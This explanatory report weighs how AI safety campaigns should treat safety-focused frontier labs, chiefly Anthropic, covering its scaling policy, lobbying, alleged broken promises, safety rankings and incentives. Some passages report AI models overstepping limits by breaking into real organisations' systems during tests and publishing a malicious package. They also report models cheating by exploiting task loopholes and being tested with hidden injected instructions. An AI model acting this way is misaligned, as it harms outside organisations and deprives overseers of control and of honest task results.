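# Whether AI safety campaigns should single out or spare safety-focused frontier labs

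## The labs, the campaigns and the choice between them

AI safety campaigns press governments and companies to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, from the misuse of present systems to the loss of human control over future ones. Most of their demands concern frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general AI models. Some of these labs say they exist to reduce AI risk, and this report calls them safety-focused whether or not the claim is true. A safety-focused lab may support a bill that its competitors oppose while training the kind of model that campaigners want to stop. Campaigners disagree about whether to treat such a lab as an ally, as an opponent like the other labs, or as the worst of them.

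Most of the dispute concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and most of it has taken place in the United States, around state and federal bills.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela came to believe in 2020 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was putting speed ahead of safety, and they left with about 15 like-minded colleagues. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that the dispute was partly about releasing and selling models. In Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023), the founders say they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. OpenAI declined to comment for that piece, so the article's account of the dispute is the founders' own.

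The founders built the claim into the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, a company controlled by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to shareholders. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without matching safeguards, even if that meant pausing while rivals continued.

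Anthropic's main explanation for building a technology it fears is a theory it calls the "race to the top". According to this theory, a lab makes models good enough to win customers, adds costly safeguards and shows that it can still compete. Rivals then have to match the safeguards or lose business, which raises the standard across the industry. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes the goal as a market in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". Dario Amodei restated the theory in October 2026, in a reply to a critic that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei added that, in his experience, the pressure on rivals works far better when the company applying it is at the frontier, a condition that matters a good deal to campaigners.

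A second argument for being at the frontier is that the most dangerous faults will appear in the most capable models, so a lab needs access to those models to find and correct them. Vox reports Anthropic's reasoning that tests on the fifth most powerful model would do little about the gravest risks, and that the company can be sure of access to the most powerful models only by building them. This argument is about research rather than influence, so it could hold even if no rival ever copied anything Anthropic did.

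Both arguments make a leading market position part of the safety plan, and critics dispute this. The LessWrong post *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that competition fixes some faults, because customers complain about an unreliable model and its maker hurries to repair it. But this depends on customers noticing the fault, and it is much less clear what would make rivals match a precaution against a danger that no customer has met, or one that arises inside a lab before release. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), argues that if the most worried people are building the technology, everyone else gains permission to build it too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who understood the risks well and were "locked in a race to get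 there first" (Fortune, 2026).

The theory therefore needs rivals to copy the leading lab's caution more than its AI development, and it needs that lab to keep its safety promises while it waits for them, even when doing so hurts its business. The second condition was tested in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its RSP pledge to pause alone, citing competitive pressure and the lack of regulation, according to Vox. By that account, rivals had not followed far enough for Anthropic to keep the pledge. In the company's defence, Amodei lists choices that cost it money, such as keeping its Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026 while it strengthened safeguards against hacking. If the list is accurate, it is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some money for safety, but it doesn't show whether other labs will.

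### Why the argument is mostly about Anthropic

Other developers have made similar claims. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit that meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, launched xAI in July 2023 and argued that an AI with a strong drive to understand the universe would be safer for humanity than the alternatives. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, left OpenAI and in June 2024 started Safe Superintelligence, which said that safe superintelligence would be its only goal and only product. A campaigner might reasonably infer from OpenAI's history that a lab's founding story is weak evidence about its later conduct.

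Of the labs that say they focus on safety, Anthropic has taken that claim furthest into politics. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* says no lab has pushed harder for regulation, and lists its support for state laws and its proposal for a regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that would screen advanced models before release. Vox credits Anthropic with helping to write the AI safety laws of California and New York. A campaign for such laws is likely to find Anthropic involved in drafting them, and has to decide how to treat the company.

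Anthropic is also very large. Its listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion and valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. A small lab with a safety mission could plausibly claim to be mainly a research project that also sells products. Anthropic no longer fits that description, and how it uses its position affects the whole industry, for better or worse.

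### Who the campaigners are

Legislative groups draft bills, find lawmakers to carry them and lobby for their passage. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit in San Francisco, were both sponsors of SB 1047, the California bill of 2024 on catastrophic risks from AI. (A sponsor, in California, is an outside group that proposes a bill and organises support for it.)

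Pause and stop groups want to halt frontier AI development. PauseAI campaigns for an international agreement to halt it, while Stop AI also uses civil disobedience. Stop AI members blocked the entrance to Anthropic's offices on the day of the company's listing, as IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026).

Watchdogs such as the Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston founded, compare what companies do with what they promised and report where the two differ. This work depends on labs having made promises, so a company with a detailed safety framework gives watchdogs more to check than one with none.

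AI ethics groups focus on harms that people suffer now, such as fraud, surveillance and errors in automated systems. Many never accepted the idea of a safety-focused lab. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has concentrated on possible catastrophes and given too little attention to harm from existing products.

Labour unions are concerned about AI's effects on jobs and pay, its use in monitoring workers, and the copying of their members' voices and faces. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, but these concerns give unions no particular reason to care which lab has the best account of extinction risk.

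### Four ways to treat a safety-focused lab

Blanket opposition means opposing every frontier lab in the same terms. Holly Elmore, the founder and director of PauseAI US, takes this position in *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed"). Her demand covers "ALL frontier AI", though the title names only Anthropic and she thinks the company's reputation for safety does a distinct harm. In her view, it is wrong, even with good intentions, to try to build superintelligence without both scientific consensus on its safety and the public's consent.

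Exemption means criticising the industry but not its safety-focused labs. Campaigners seldom announce this as a policy, since they can do it simply by choosing other targets. Elmore, who opposes exemption, reports that many people on Twitter suggest she go after only xAI, OpenAI and DeepMind. She answers that if such a campaign succeeded, Anthropic would be the only lab left and the campaigners would have won the race for it. Supporters of exemption might say instead that a movement with little money should start with the companies that resist it most.

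Graded treatment means praising or criticising each lab act by act, using one published standard. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, does this formally in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 it graded seven developers on the same indicators, and Anthropic came first with a C+. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, takes a similar approach, less formally. He credits Anthropic with bold stands that involved considerable sacrifice, calls other decisions deeply disappointing, and holds that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

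Singling out means making one safety-focused lab the main target of a campaign. The clearest example is *The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026, whose signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its organisers acknowledge that rivals are in the same race, but say they chose Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. The National, in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), counted at least 80 prominent signatories. They include Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, so the leaders of a group that grades all the labs can also join a campaign against one. A campaign may also grade labs in its lobbying while opposing all of them at its marches.

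### Some terms from law and politics

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated firm shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public. People accuse Anthropic of it in two nearly opposite ways. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted by Albergotti. The theory is that strict rules protect large firms, because safety tests and compliance staff are a modest expense for Anthropic or Google but could ruin a start-up. According to Mint, CAIS alleges that Anthropic supported regulation in public while trying to weaken bills in California and New York. This accusation implies that the company wants rules too weak to constrain it. Both accusations could be true of different bills, but evidence for one does not support the other.

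A legislative floor is a minimum duty that a law sets for every developer it covers. Lawmakers often copy this duty from what some companies already do, which makes the law easier to pass but limits its effect.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Suppose that Congress required every frontier lab to publish a safety framework. If states could still require labs to hire outside auditors, the federal rule would be a floor. If the law barred states from adding anything, the rule would be a ceiling, and a state that already required audits could no longer do so. Supporters of preemption say that companies cannot sensibly follow as many as 50 sets of rules. Safety campaigners worry that a weak national law could override stronger state ones. Anthropic had defended state laws against preemption, so it caused much trouble when a leak in October 2026 revealed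 that the company had been circulating its own draft federal bill. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191* (2026), judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a similar proposal. By his account, it would have preempted a good deal of state law.

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must report its donors. A 501(c)(4) is a non-profit that may lobby freely and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity. It need not name its donors to the public. A 501(c)(4) can also give to a super PAC, and the public record then shows the non-profit's name but not its donors' names.

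According to Vox, investors in OpenAI and other opponents of state regulation have put $100 million into Leading the Future, a super PAC, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that works with affiliated super PACs, though Vox calls it a PAC.

### Timeline, July 2024 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2024 | Anthropic asks California legislators to amend SB 1047 | Anthropic's letter |
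| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Newsom's veto message |
| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic endorses SB 53, a California bill on transparency at frontier labs | Anthropic's announcement |
| October 2025 | David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture | Albergotti |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause alone if safeguards fall short | Mint |
| February 2026 | Anthropic enters election funding against Leading the Future | Vox |
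| 28 July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask the US government for tools to pace development | Axios |
| 7 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic | Fortune |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft federal bill leaks | Mowshowitz |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files its prospectus | Anthropic |
| 18 November 2026 | Signatories publish *The MisAnthropic Statement* | The National |
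| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq; more than 100 people protest at its headquarters | IBTimes UK |

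## Judging whether a lab's record earns it different treatment

Before a campaign spares a lab, or attacks it more than the others, it needs a standard for judging records that it would apply to any lab. It can list what the lab has promised, check which promises the lab kept, changed or dropped, and compare the lab's conduct with that of its rivals. The campaign then has to ask whether being better than rivals is good enough, given how dangerous the technology may be. Anthropic is a good test case because it has published unusually detailed promises, which also make any breach easier to find.

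### The promise to pause

Anthropic's most important promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the stronger the safeguards it would need against theft and misuse. ASL-2 covered the models of the day. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting on their own. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for their level.

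This promise depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards. A footnote ruled out the excuse that a catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models would be acceptable because other companies' models posed one too. In its announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

By May 2025, Anthropic had added an exception to the promise. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company to pause training if a new model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place. But under another footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. The company would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government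 to act.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and moved this reasoning into the main text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one:

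- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

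That leaves out the case of a careless rival close behind, where the 2023 promise would have hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification adds nothing a campaign could hold Anthropic to. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

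The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so its case to governments and other companies was weak. The political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that later levels would need. The company says it could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

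The argument is serious, and a campaigner who wants binding rules for everyone will agree with much of it. But Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it instead wrote a footnote suggesting the opposite, and it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It released itself from the promise before the promise had ever required it to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update so far, and it too describes the old text as a commitment to pause. A campaign should record that Anthropic dropped the promise and, in the company's favour, that it explained the decision in public.

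Anthropic did better on other promises. In May 2025 it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, including software that screens questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also credits the RSP with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, which gives some support to the race-to-the-top argument.

The smaller changes reflect less well on Anthropic. In 2023 the company promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and it dropped that promise in October 2024. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic also reported some lapses under the first RSP. In one case, a round of tests finished three days late, and the new policy extended the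 interval between tests from three months to six. The three-day delay was trivial, but it is more worrying that the company several times loosened a rule when it became awkward.

### Samin's list of broken promises

Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, compiled a long list of such complaints before version 3.0 appeared. He argues that Anthropic's staff should regard the company as an ordinary frontier lab trying to win a race. When he reports something new, he leaves most of his sources unnamed to protect them, though he says he reviewed supporting documents in some cases. The table separates claims that anyone can check from those that depend on these sources or on Samin's inference.

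| Allegation | On the public record | Unnamed sources or inference | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders gave the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then did so | Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern both described that impression after talking to Amodei; Anthropic presented Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 as ahead of its peers | Nishad Singh, another early investor, had the same impression | Some employees said this was never an explicit commitment |
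| Anthropic does not act as if AI may prove very hard to control, as it said in 2023 that it should | The 2023 statement; Amodei's remark in July 2025 that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that control would be impossible | Samin infers from the company's silence that it either has not thought about how it would recognise such a situation or prefers not to publish its conclusions | Samin records none |
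| Governance is too weak to resist investors | Amodei wrote a memo defending the pursuit of money from Gulf states | People familiar with the leaders' thinking say the RSP's wording has little effect on their decisions | Amodei wrote that the company should refuse if investors asked for concessions |
| Departing staff signed secret agreements not to criticise Anthropic | Neel Nanda, who signed one, confirmed that it forbade him to mention it | The company rejected at least one employee's objection | Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against people with safety concerns |
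| Lobbying contradicts the company's public support for regulation | Letters on SB 1047; co-founder Jack Clark's statement that New York's RAISE Act put smaller companies at risk | Private lobbying in Europe against mandatory safety frameworks, and in Washington for preemption | A spokesperson said the company wanted SB 1047 to focus on frontier safety and to be more adaptable |
| Anthropic weakened the RSP quietly | Successive versions of the text, and a change log that did not mention the dropped ASL-4 promise until version 2.1 | Samin believes leaders use the RSP mainly for communication | Anthropic calls the policy a living document and publishes its versions |
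| The company's real purpose is to build advanced AI | Its certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit | Samin reads this as incompatible with a pause | Anthropic says it exists to make sure transformative AI helps people flourish |

The complaint about secret agreements has the best evidence, because a named signatory confirmed it and the company admitted using such terms. It also matters because campaigns depend on former employees to learn what happens inside labs, and these agreements could have kept them quiet. McCandlish described some of the agreements as "unclear" about whether people could disclose them, but Nanda contradicted him. Anthropic has since written into the RSP that such clauses may not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

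The complaint about the frontier is harder to judge. Nobody has produced a written promise, but more than one person came away from conversations with Amodei believing roughly the same thing, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. A careful campaign could say that early investors understood Anthropic to have promised this, but not that Anthropic did promise it.

Several of the lobbying claims would be damaging if true, but they rest on sources readers can't question. Campaigners who repeat them as fact will struggle to defend them when the company denies them. Samin's use of "lie" also needs care. The RAISE Act, as he describes it, covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing, so Clark's warning about smaller companies looks wrong, but that doesn't show that Clark believed it was wrong.

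Samin's best general argument is that if the company were only learning from experience, its positions should move both ways, yet they keep moving towards those of a less cautious company. Some changes since he wrote go the other way. Version 3.0 requires published Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the reviewers. However, these additions mostly require the company to disclose more, and they don't replace the rule that could have made it stop.

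### How the rivals compare

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition appeared in July. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing and safety frameworks to whistleblowing and plans for controlling very advanced AI. It used public material and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area against absolute standards, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

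| Lab | Overall grade | Score | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

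Anthropic led in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment. Whether Anthropic passes depends on where the campaign sets the pass mark. The institute describes only an F as failing, so Anthropic passes comfortably, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also pass with a D-. That's a low bar for companies whose products might cause a catastrophe. If the campaign requires a B, Anthropic falls short by 0.34 points, nearly as much as its 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. On existential safety, which covers plans to keep control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival, Anthropic is almost two points below a B, and no lab scores higher.

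The grades depend on judgement, and the institute keeps each expert's marks confidential. The institute is a campaigning organisation, and one of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which sponsored SB 1047. Hostility to the industry might lower all the grades, but it would hardly explain why Anthropic came first. A more likely bias is towards labs that publish more, because they give the experts more to credit even if their unpublished conduct is no better.

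The experts criticised Anthropic for abandoning its promise to pause and recommended that it reverse the change. But they also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges. Axios led with this finding in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's retreat is therefore a reason not to exempt it, but a poor reason to single it out.

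Support for a halt is also a poor guide. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The institute counts six current Anthropic employees, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI among the signatories, but nobody from the leadership of any of the three. The only chief executive of a graded lab to sign was Peng Zhang of Z.ai, which received a D-.

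In tests of the models themselves, OpenAI performs close to Anthropic and sometimes better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted its attacks, while an attacker could get such help from xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

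Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes in a task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When attackers hid instructions in material the models were reading, Google's newest models resisted best, with Anthropic's close behind. A campaign that spared Anthropic because of such results would have trouble justifying not sparing OpenAI too.

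### Costly acts and failures

A lab's sacrifices are better evidence of its priorities than its publications, provided that outsiders can see them. Anthropic made a visible sacrifice when it refused the US military unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the Pentagon contract as a result, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. A firm that wanted only a reputation for caution could probably have gained one by giving up less.

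But the refusal was narrower than many people might assume. The index's experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) traces that report to the Washington Post. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. The link remains an allegation, but even if it is false, Amodei's answer shows that the company's limits allow its models to help choose targets so long as a person approves the strike.

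Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. At least as far as promises go, this is what the race to the top is supposed to produce. In a second essay at the end of November, Amodei proposed making such evaluators compulsory, modeled on bank supervisors and with access like that of employees. The conservative site Hot Air, which is hostile to Anthropic, objects that the evaluators would come from a small field that Anthropic and its associates helped to fund.

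A campaign can test that objection by asking whether the embedded evaluators meet the conditions Anthropic already sets for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. It can also ask whether the evaluators may publish what they find, and what access Anthropic gives outsiders more generally. In September, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cited a Financial Times report that the UK's AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

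Amodei also wrote in the November essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment". (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in this industry if the company chose it. One critic quoted by Hot Air thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and gave the delay a noble explanation. Outsiders can't tell which happened, so the delay deserves less weight than the lost contract. An evaluator with access to the original schedule and the reasons for changing it could settle the matter, and a campaign could reasonably ask for that.

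Amodei's other proposals include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a lab may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. This is meant to keep recursive self-improvement under human control. According to Hot Air, he says Anthropic already follows his principles voluntarily. That claim is specific enough to check, but until someone does, it should be counted among the lab's promises rather than its sacrifices.

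The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 weigh against all this. According to Anadolu Agency, three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious package that Mythos 5 made for PyPI, a public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems. OpenAI disclosed a comparable failure that month, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

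Losing a contract on principle suggests that a company's leaders mean what they say, but sincere people can still run a test badly, and the break-ins raise doubts about whether the company can control what it builds. To exempt Anthropic, a campaign would have to trust both its leaders' sincerity and its control of its models, and after July 2026 it's hard to see how a campaign could trust the second. The campaign should count the break-ins against Anthropic but not the disclosure, because labs that suffer more for reporting an accident than for hiding it will learn to report less.

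### Better than rivals, or good enough

When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", City AM reported. Both could be right, because Anthropic was comparing itself with its competitors, while Coxon was comparing both companies with what the danger requires. The index and the model tests broadly support Anthropic's claim.

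Anthropic's own head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, although he considers the risk from current models low. If that estimate is anywhere near right, even the lab with the best precautions in the industry may be doing something no public authority would knowingly permit.

Anthropic has also published a standard that campaigns can use to judge it. Version 3.0 of its RSP sets out what the company thinks every frontier developer should do, alongside its own plans. It says the developer of a model that could greatly accelerate AI research should be able to argue strongly that neither attackers backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such a model is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse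 records of all critical development work, and test its safeguards harder. It expects to lead the industry but does not guarantee safety at that level. It promises that its Risk Reports will describe any gap between its measures and its recommendations, so a campaign can follow the gap in the company's own reports.

People who defend a relative standard usually argue that every lab fails an absolute one, so it can't help anyone choose between them. If somebody is going to build these systems anyway, even a modest difference in care may matter a great deal. That is a good reason to notice differences and to support a lab when it does better than its rivals, but a much weaker reason to leave that lab out of demands for binding rules. Anthropic itself argues that it cannot safely keep the strictest promises alone, and a company in that position needs rules that apply to every lab, including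 its own.

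## Choosing between attacking all labs, sparing some and grading each

Two campaigners who agree about Anthropic's record could still choose different stances, because the choice also depends on a campaign's goals and on how labs, lawmakers and the public respond.

### The case for opposing every lab

Elmore thinks many people feel they can't oppose the AI industry unless all of it is bad, so one apparently good company protects the rest from opposition, however reckless they are. She also blames Anthropic for two excuses that the whole industry has adopted: that safety research requires building advanced AI, and that a careful company crowds out careless ones. She thinks the second excuse ignores whatever Anthropic could do to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

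Her argument against sparing Anthropic is based on how other people campaign. They attack X and Meta over their chatbots' behaviour, and OpenAI over its chief executive's honesty. A better-behaved lab can avoid such campaigns and may even gain customers from them. She therefore expects a movement that spares Anthropic to let Anthropic win the race, and she thinks only opposition to building superintelligence can put pressure on the company.

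That is a strong objection to boycotts, because customers who leave OpenAI need an alternative. It is a weaker objection to campaigns for legislation. A law on frontier models would normally bind Anthropic as well as OpenAI, even if its campaigners had never criticized Anthropic. The greater risk is that campaigners trust Anthropic too much and let it weaken the bill.

Elmore's claim about legitimacy rests on her impression of how people think, and the effect could be the opposite. The blogger Brangus observes in *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend* that people judge Anthropic against the other labs, and that it looks good because they look so bad. If so, a careful lab should also make careless ones look worse, and lawmakers can point to it when a rival calls a safeguard impossible. Brangus still thinks the comparison is a mistake, arguing that if four companies were opening portals to let in superior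 beings from another dimension, people should ask how any of it was legal instead of admiring the company that sometimes lobbied for portal regulation.

Another argument for blanket opposition rests on the labs' funding rather than their character. Training frontier models costs so much that only big technology companies and large investors can pay for it, and they expect a return. A lab that might hold back a finished model for ethical reasons is a poor investment. If it disappoints its backers, it loses money and chips, falls behind, and a less scrupulous company takes its place. The labs still at the frontier will therefore be those that behave like profit maximisers, whatever their founders intended, and they will keep their internal rules only until those rules become expensive. OpenAI's board found that it had little power when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, the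 company's main backer, offered to hire him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause fits this theory well. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms fits less well, because the company lost the contract. Supporters of the theory could call the refusal good marketing, but if every sacrifice counts as marketing, nothing a lab does could count against the theory. The founders' voting majority also means outside investors can't use their votes to force the company to seek higher profits. They can still decline to put in more money, and suppliers can still sell their chips to someone else.

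If the theory is right, though, it is a good reason to exempt no lab and to care more about laws than about voluntary policies. But it is a poor reason to criticise every lab equally. A profit-maximising lab responds to whatever changes its profits, including its reputation, so it will adopt a safeguard if campaigners can make doing so profitable. Campaigners give it no reason to adopt one if they will say the same about the lab either way.

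### What good conduct earns

This is the incentive case for treating labs differently, and an example shows which stances it supports. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to commit to extra safety tests that would cost it 3 units of profit. The numbers are invented. The middle columns show how much reputation the lab gains or loses through the campaign, in the same units.

| Stance | Reputation if the lab does the tests | Reputation if it refuses | Return on doing the tests | Return minus the cost of 3 |
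|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket opposition | -4 | -4 | 0 | -3 |
| Exemption | 0 | 0 | 0 | -3 |
| Graded treatment | +1 | -4 | 5 | +2 |
| Singling out, whatever the lab does | -8 | -8 | 0 | -3 |
| Singling out, with most of the attack ending if the lab does the tests | -2 | -8 | 6 | +3 |

Neither blanket opposition nor exemption gives a lab an incentive to meet a campaign's demands. An exempt lab is spared before it acts and is still spared if it refuses. People who defend exemption as a reward for good conduct usually have in mind an exemption that the lab could lose, which is a crude form of grading with only two grades.

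Exempting some labs might still influence the others. A lab that loses 4 units to criticism would give up as much as 4 units to join the exempt group. Amer and Bonardi, who study how companies respond to activists, suggest that a campaign may change an industry most when firms regulate themselves in advance to avoid an attack. But this only helps if labs have to behave better to avoid the attack. If they can avoid it by announcing a safety mission, more labs will announce one.

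Grading has a similar weakness when labs lose little by breaking promises. Suppose the campaign gives its 5 units of credit when the lab promises to do the tests, and the lab then quietly skips them. The lab keeps all 5 units, instead of the 2 it would have had left after using 3 on the tests. If the campaign withdraws all 5 units whenever it catches a broken promise, the lab does better by keeping its promise only when the chance of being caught is above 60%. If the campaign also imposes a penalty of another 5 units, that threshold falls to 30%. A campaign that can't check much therefore has to punish broken promises hard, or give credit only for what a lab has already done.

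The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the same overall grade before and after the company dropped its pledge to pause. The institute may have been right not to lower the grade, which covers many other things. But other labs could conclude that dropping a central promise does a lab very little harm.

The result also depends on how much the lab must give up. If it had to give up 30 units to run the tests, instead of 3, none of the stances in the table would persuade it. Stopping work while a careless rival is close behind is probably a sacrifice of that size, and no amount of praise from campaigners is likely to make up for it. Grading can improve labs' conduct where this requires a fairly small sacrifice, but a campaign needs a law to secure the most demanding precautions.

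People other than campaigners can also reward a lab. If customers valued the tests at 4 units, the lab would do them even under blanket opposition. As with the race to the top, though, this works best for faults that customers notice.

Grading is also harder to do well than the table suggests. Brangus sometimes praises Anthropic for a specific act, partly to show its employees that the criticism is reasonable, but finds that people take the praise for general approval. Some employees then use it as evidence that their company is great. Brangus also reports that many people in AI safety criticise labs less in public to keep good relations with them. Their work may depend on early access to models, for example. A campaign that grades labs should therefore be wary of graders who need something from the labs, and put its overall judgement of a company next to any praise.

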